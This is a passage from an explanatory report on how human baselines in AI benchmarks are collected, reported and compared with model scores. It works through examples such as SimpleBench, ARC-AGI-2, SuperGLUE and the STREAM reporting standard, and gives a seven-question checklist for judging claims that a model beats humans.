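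*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) used a broader definition of expert and a much larger group. The researchers recruited 202 people through social media and an email newsletter, then excluded 31 for failing checks, leaving out ratings or admitting to cheating. The remaining 171 each answered nine test items, which the software drew from those that earlier participants had seen least, so no single person could have much influence on the average. About 40% of the participants were doctoral or predoctoral students, so the average represents people at all career stages in neuroscience, not only established researchers.

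Preparation can also partly make up for a gap between an expert's specialism and the task. *TasteVal* recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience, then paid each to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review before starting. This is a good way to measure how well a prepared expert can do, but it would overstate how well the same person does on an unfamiliar question at work.

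### Five teams of mathematicians

*Soohak* tested several kinds of expertise on the same 79 problems. Each of the five teams of five nominally had four and a half hours. They could use the internet, programming tools and algebra software, but not AI.

The best team, mathematics undergraduates with olympiad experience, attempted only 38 of the problems and solved 30, which is 79% of those they tried but 38% of the full set. The team with two olympiad gold medallists attempted 44 and solved 25. The PhD researchers scored below both teams. The paper attributes this to the time limit, which rewards short solutions, and the wide range of topics, which makes narrow expertise less useful.

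With only one team of each kind, the results cannot separate the effect of members' backgrounds from the effect of how they worked together. The strongest team divided up the problems and checked each other's work, while the gold medallists worked in parallel and competed. Conditions also varied between sessions, and participants seemed more engaged when they shared a room. The gold medallists' five fewer solutions therefore do not show that gold medallists are worse at these problems.

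The five teams' combined score, counting a problem as solved if any team solved it, was 50.6%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 60.8% with one attempt per problem, solving eight more problems than the 25 people did between them and 18 more than the best team. This is evidence that the model solves more of these problems than such teams can in four and a half hours. It is much weaker evidence about what a mathematician could do in a week, particularly as participants tended to avoid long problems that weren't necessarily difficult.

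The organisers also deliberately made hard problems a larger share of the 79 than of the full benchmark. The teams' scores therefore can't be compared with a model's score on the full benchmark unless the organisers reweight them by difficulty.

### One robotics expert

For *FactoryBench* (2026), one robotics expert answered 60 questions about sensor recordings from industrial robots and could use any tools except language models. The first level of questions covers what the robot is doing, the second how a fault or collision will affect it, and the third what would have happened if an event had occurred earlier.

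| Level | Expert | Best model on the same items |
|---|---|---|
| State of the robot | 96.2% | 71.2% |
| Effect of an event | 98.0% | 66.2% |
| Hypothetical event | 62.5% | Expert did not lead |

These scores include partial credit. One expert is enough to support the researchers' main conclusion about the first two levels, that the recordings contain the information needed to answer. If one person can answer nearly everything correctly, unclear questions or missing data can't explain most of the models' errors.

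One expert is not enough to estimate expert performance. A t interval can't be calculated from a single score, and this person may have been unusually good. The researchers attribute the expert's lower score on the third level to a lack of good tools for this kind of prediction. But the expert may have been weak at it, or the answer key may be imprecise, because it comes from a second run of a physical robot that can never exactly repeat the first. Having two more experts answer the same questions independently would help distinguish these explanations. If all three gave the same answer and it differed from the key, the key would be the first thing to check.

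### The cost of experts

The main objection to testing experts is that they cost too much, which is true for some tasks. Reading alone took TasteVal's 24 experts a total of 96 to 384 hours. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also recommends using a power calculation to work out how many participants a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Detecting a small difference may require dozens of specialists.

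A small expert test is much cheaper, especially for benchmark authors who already pay experts to write questions. Sehwag and colleagues spent $336,000 and 7,380 hours of expert time to create SciPredict, or about $46 an hour. At that rate, three experts could each spend two hours answering 40 items for a total of less than $300. If each item took half an hour, as it did for GPQA's non-experts, the total would be about $2,700. *Soohak* paid its 25 human participants $340 each, or $8,500 in total, compared with a budget of $260,000 for the problems.

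Researchers can reduce the cost further by testing experts only on the kinds of items where they could score much higher than non-experts. Suppose 60 of a benchmark's 100 items require finding a fact in a passage, and 40 require a financial calculation. Non-experts average 97% on the fact-finding items and 40% on the calculations, or 74% overall. The researchers give three experts a random 20 of the calculation items, on which the experts average 85% and the non-experts 40%.

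The 45-point gap on calculations adds 18 points to the overall gap, because calculations make up 40% of the benchmark. Experts can lead by at most three points on the reading items, which adds at most another 1.8. If the experts are no worse than non-experts at reading, the estimated overall gap is between 18 and 20 points, before allowing for sampling error. Sixty expert answers are enough for this estimate, and testing the experts on the reading items would hardly change it.

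The researchers have to choose the experts' questions by type, using labels they assigned before anyone answered. If they gave the experts the questions that most non-experts had missed, they would repeat the selection effect in GPQA Diamond. Some of the non-experts' wrong answers would be bad luck, so the gap between experts and non-experts would look larger than it is.

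## Judging a published claim that a model beats humans

A reader can check a claim that a model beats humans by asking seven questions about the human score. The order matters, because a good answer to a later question can't make up for a bad answer to an earlier one. For example, a narrow confidence interval doesn't help if the researchers tested the wrong people.

1. Who took the test? "Humans" may mean crowd workers or professionals, and on FinQA those two groups scored 40 points apart. Without a description of the people, the reader can't tell which group the model has passed.
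2. How many people were there? Some reports give only the number of answers, and 500 answers can come from five people. Without the number of people, nobody can work out how much the score might change with a different group.
3. Which items did they answer? If people answered a sample and the model answered everything, the sample may have been easier or harder than the rest. If the authors kept only the items that their testers got right, the human score is too high.
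4. What were the conditions? Time, tools, practice, pay and the number of answer options can all change the score. In the HumanVQA experiment, the viewing conditions alone decided whether seven of the 20 models came out above or below people.
5. How did the researchers turn the answers into one score? Counting an item as solved when anyone gets it right gives a much higher score than averaging people's results.
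6. What is the interval for the difference? Without one, a lead of a few points may be luck. An interval for the model's score alone leaves out the uncertainty about the people.
7. Does the conclusion name the people tested? A study of nine engineering practitioners supports a sentence about practitioners like them. A headline about "humans" or "experts" claims more than that, however careful the study was.

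A claim can still be true when the paper leaves out one of these details. The reader can assume the plausible answer least favourable to the claim and check whether the claim still holds. It often will if the model leads by 40 points, but with a three-point lead, almost any of these details could reverse the result.

### SuperGLUE in 2023

Declerck and colleagues asked most of these questions about SuperGLUE in a 2023 critique. By then, the human baseline ranked eighth on the benchmark's leaderboard, and the best models outscored it on six of ten datasets (the eight main tasks and two diagnostic sets).

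The models answered every question in each test set, but people usually answered only some of them. On BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, people answered 100 questions, or about 3% of the test set. On WiC, where the reader decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, they answered 300 out of 1,400.

Declerck and colleagues say the most glaring problem with the comparison is that people and models were not scored on the same set of questions. People answered a random sample, which is as likely to raise their score as to lower it, so the main effect is to make the score less certain. They scored 89.0% on BoolQ, and the Wilson interval for 89 right answers out of 100 runs from 81% to 94%. The five leading models scored between 90.5% and 92.4%, all inside that interval. SuperGLUE's organisers held the answer key, so they could have removed this uncertainty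 by also scoring the models on the same 100 questions.

The scoring rules differed too. Most of the human scores were majority votes, but the WiC score of 80.0% was the average of four individual scores. It was still above the best model's 77.7%, and a majority vote might have widened that lead. On SQuAD 1.1, an older reading test, researchers compared one worker's answer with those of the other workers, so the human score could drop when two people chose different but acceptable phrases from the passage. The best system led people by 8.3 points on that test.

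Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD, another reading task, to $23.75 for the baselines that SuperGLUE collected itself. The pay for MultiRC, in which several answers to a question can be right, is unknown. People scored 81.8 on MultiRC and the best model scored 89.6. Declerck and colleagues suspect that poor pay lowered some of these human scores, but they also found mistakes in the answer keys. For one MultiRC question about what changes an object's motion, the key marks "Mass of the object" as right and "The object's mass" as wrong, so a careful reader could match the key on both only by luck. Without a new test, nobody can tell how much of the 7.8-point gap comes from pay and how much from the key.

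The critique concludes that researchers had no real evidence for superhuman performance, and that the same flawed comparisons can't show that people are still better either. It recommends that researchers publish each person's answers, which would help with several of the seven questions. Readers could then calculate the average, the majority vote, the best and worst individual scores and an interval.

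### How often the answers are missing

Of the 101 image benchmarks that Kang and colleagues checked, 52 had no human baseline and another 28 (27.7%) gave a human score without the number of participants. Readers could therefore calculate a confidence interval for at most 21 of them. Only one paper stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues point out that the original studies may still have been careful, but readers can't check whether they were.

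For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmark papers from leading machine learning and language conferences, using a standard questionnaire. They recorded a human baseline in 146 cases and none in 305. These counts total 451, slightly more than the number of papers, but the share with a baseline is about a third either way. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

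The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers filled in the questionnaire for the same paper, they agreed only moderately on average, although whether a paper has a human baseline is probably one of the easier questions. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference.

A missing human baseline does little harm if the authors make no claim about people. A human score reported without details is more of a problem, because readers can compare it with a model's score but can't judge whether the comparison is fair.

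### What STREAM asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* sets requirements for the reports that AI companies publish about a model's ability to help with chemical or biological weapons. It was developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, universities, non-profits and AI companies. A report can meet each requirement at a minimum level or earn full credit.

| Topic | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
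|---|---|---|
| People | Number and qualifications; for experts, their field and their education or experience | How the researchers recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Score | A suitable summary figure | Its uncertainty, the reason for choosing it, and any important differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the researchers motivated people, how long a typical question took, and any problems during the test |
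| If there is no human baseline | A reason, and another way to interpret the model's score | Details supporting the reason, why the alternative is valid, and its main uncertainties |

A company that claims its model beats humans has to say in its own report who was tested and how, even if another organisation ran the human test and published the details elsewhere. Otherwise readers have to look up the original study, and they may find that it used different questions or a different answer format.

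Under the standard, a company can leave out a human baseline mainly when testing people would be infeasible, for instance because it is illegal or dangerous, or uninformative because models already score far above experts. The company can then compare its model with a more capable one, or ask a panel of experts which scores would worry them. But if each new model is only slightly ahead of the last, comparing models only with each other can hide how capable they have all become.

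The requirements cover most of the first six questions, but they apply to the reporting, not the quality of the test. A company could test three people, describe them fully and still have a very uncertain baseline. For advice on running the test, the standard refers readers to Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), whose *Position* calls for more rigorous and transparent human baselines and provides a reporting checklist.

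*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models had taken a version of the same virology test. The Gemini report gave confidence intervals for the model's scores but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Readers therefore couldn't use any of the reports to calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the model and experts.

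Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to the Gemini results. The model scored higher than experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Without the expert scores, readers could see only that the model had improved on earlier Gemini models.

The added scores are not fully comparable either, as Reed and colleagues note. On the virology test, the experts had to find every correct option, while Gemini had to pick only one. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% when it had to pick one option and 44% when it had to find every correct one, although the questions also differed slightly. The difference in format therefore makes Gemini look better relative to the experts.

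### SimpleBench and its nine people

SimpleBench contains just over 200 questions about space, time, social situations and misleading wording, each with six options. The questions are meant to be easy for people without specialist knowledge and hard for models. Nine such people averaged 83.7%. SimpleBench listed OpenAI's o1-preview, then one of the leading models, at 41.7%.

Models have since caught up. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by a company that makes an AI web browser, gives these scores from the leaderboard of September 8, 2026:

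| | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest individual human score | 95.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 86.5% |
| Average of nine people | 83.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% |

The nine people were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics. Each answered 25 questions, with pen and paper and about three minutes per question. The researchers warned them to expect wordplay and traps. The models' standard prompt, which Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* reproduces, includes an instruction to pick the most realistic answer but no mention of traps. Such warnings changed older models' scores considerably, according to Tabbit, so the difference in instructions may favour people.

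Nine people with 25 questions each would give 225 answers to 204 questions, so most questions had only one human answer. If that answer was wrong, a reader can't tell from it whether the person made a mistake or the question was unclear.

The reported scores also don't quite fit this description. If everyone answered exactly 25 questions, each score would be a multiple of 4%, so nobody could have scored 95.4%. The possible averages nearest to the reported one would be 83.6% and 84.0%. Some people may have answered a different number of questions, or the researchers may have weighted the answers.

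The leaderboard lists only one individual human score, the highest, but that score and the average together limit how precise the baseline can be. The spread of scores is smallest if the other eight people all scored about 82%. Even then, the 95% t interval for the average runs from about 80% to 87%, which includes Fable 5.1's 86.6%. The baseline therefore can't show that Fable 5.1 does better than people like these.

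A realistic interval is wider, because luck on 25 questions would give the nine people's scores a standard deviation of about 7 points even if they were all equally able. That interval would run from about 78% to 89%, which includes the scores of all four models in the table. When the uncertainty in Fable 5.1's own score is added, the interval for its lead runs from about −4 to +10 points. The researchers would need more than 50 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 2.9 points, even if they treated the model's score as exact.

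The same nine people were enough when o1-preview scored 41.7%. No plausible spread among nine scores could close a gap of 42 points.

SimpleBench does well on the last of the seven questions because it describes the participants as non-specialists and the sample as small. Epoch AI calls the baseline "provisional". SimpleBench's earlier description, *Simple Bench*, was less careful and said that English speakers could score 90% or more. At least one of the nine participants did, but the average was six points below 90%.

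### What the human figure for ARC-AGI-2 measured

ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 successor to the original ARC puzzles, had a much larger human sample, but its scoring causes confusion. ARC Prize paid 407 people to solve puzzles in a conference room in San Diego. Each person tried an average of 33 test grids from a pool of 1,848. The organisers kept the tasks that at least two people had solved within two attempts, so the leaderboard's 100% for the "human panel" doesn't measure the average participant's accuracy.

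ARC Prize designed the newer puzzles to be harder than the original ARC. They took people 2.7 minutes on average, whereas people could often solve the original ones almost instantly. Yet the leaderboard's human figures make the newer puzzles look slightly easier for people. The figure for the original ARC is 98%, which is the score of one person who attempted all 100 private tasks.

The average person scored far below 100% on the 120 semi-private tasks that the leaderboard uses to rank models. Nine or ten people tried each task, and an average of about 4.8 solved it, which is roughly 48% to 53%. The technical report also gives an average of 75%, but that covers all the test grids that ARC Prize kept, many of them from an easier public training set.

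The choice of human figure became important when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%, which was about half the leaderboard's standard for human performance but about equal to the average tester's score. The Wilson interval for 52.9% on 120 tasks runs from 44% to 62%, so the result showed no clear difference from the average tester and did not establish that AI had surpassed people. Google's Gemini Deep Think later scored 85%, which is clearly above the average, and newer models have scored higher.

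The meaning of that lead depends on why people solved only about half the tasks. Some tasks may have more than one reasonable answer, which is partly why ARC Prize allows two attempts. But if a model can find 85% of the intended answers, ambiguity can't explain most of the human failures.

Payment is a more likely cause. As in the ARC-AGI-3 sessions, people had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each success, which gave them a reason to skip hard tasks. So the average probably understates what they could have done with more time and a reason to keep trying.

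Some very hard tasks may also have passed the two-person rule by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a task, the chance that at least two of nine testers solve it is about 26%. The human score is also higher because ARC Prize dropped the tasks that its testers found hardest, and because solving one test grid was enough when a task had several, as about a third did.

A model that scores 85% does better on these tasks than the average tester did under those conditions. The study doesn't show whether the model also does better than the best human solvers, because each tester saw only a small part of the set and nobody has an individual score on all 120 tasks.

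### When a small sample is enough

Many benchmark authors collected human scores only to show that people could do the task. Kang and colleagues defend them on these grounds, though they couldn't reproduce some of the published scores. On MMVP, another image benchmark, the published human score was 95.7%, but Kang and colleagues' participants averaged 82.5% in the easiest condition. The two tests used different formats and had different purposes, so the lower score doesn't make the original one wrong.

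A few people can be enough to show that a task is solvable. One robotics expert did this for the first two levels of FactoryBench. A second person's independent success helps rule out luck. Researchers don't need a representative sample for this purpose, because they aren't estimating an average.

Published human scores tend to be high because authors who want to show that a benchmark is fair have good reason to test capable people and give them plenty of time. In the audit by Kang and colleagues, 40 of the 47 human accuracies were above 70%.

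When a model approaches the human score, readers can mistake that score for an estimate of typical human performance. Authors can reduce the confusion by labelling the score "solvable by people" instead of "human performance". Before claiming that a model has overtaken people, they can test a larger group on the same items as the model. SimpleBench has reached the point where such a test matters, since its leading models are now within the uncertainty of its human score.
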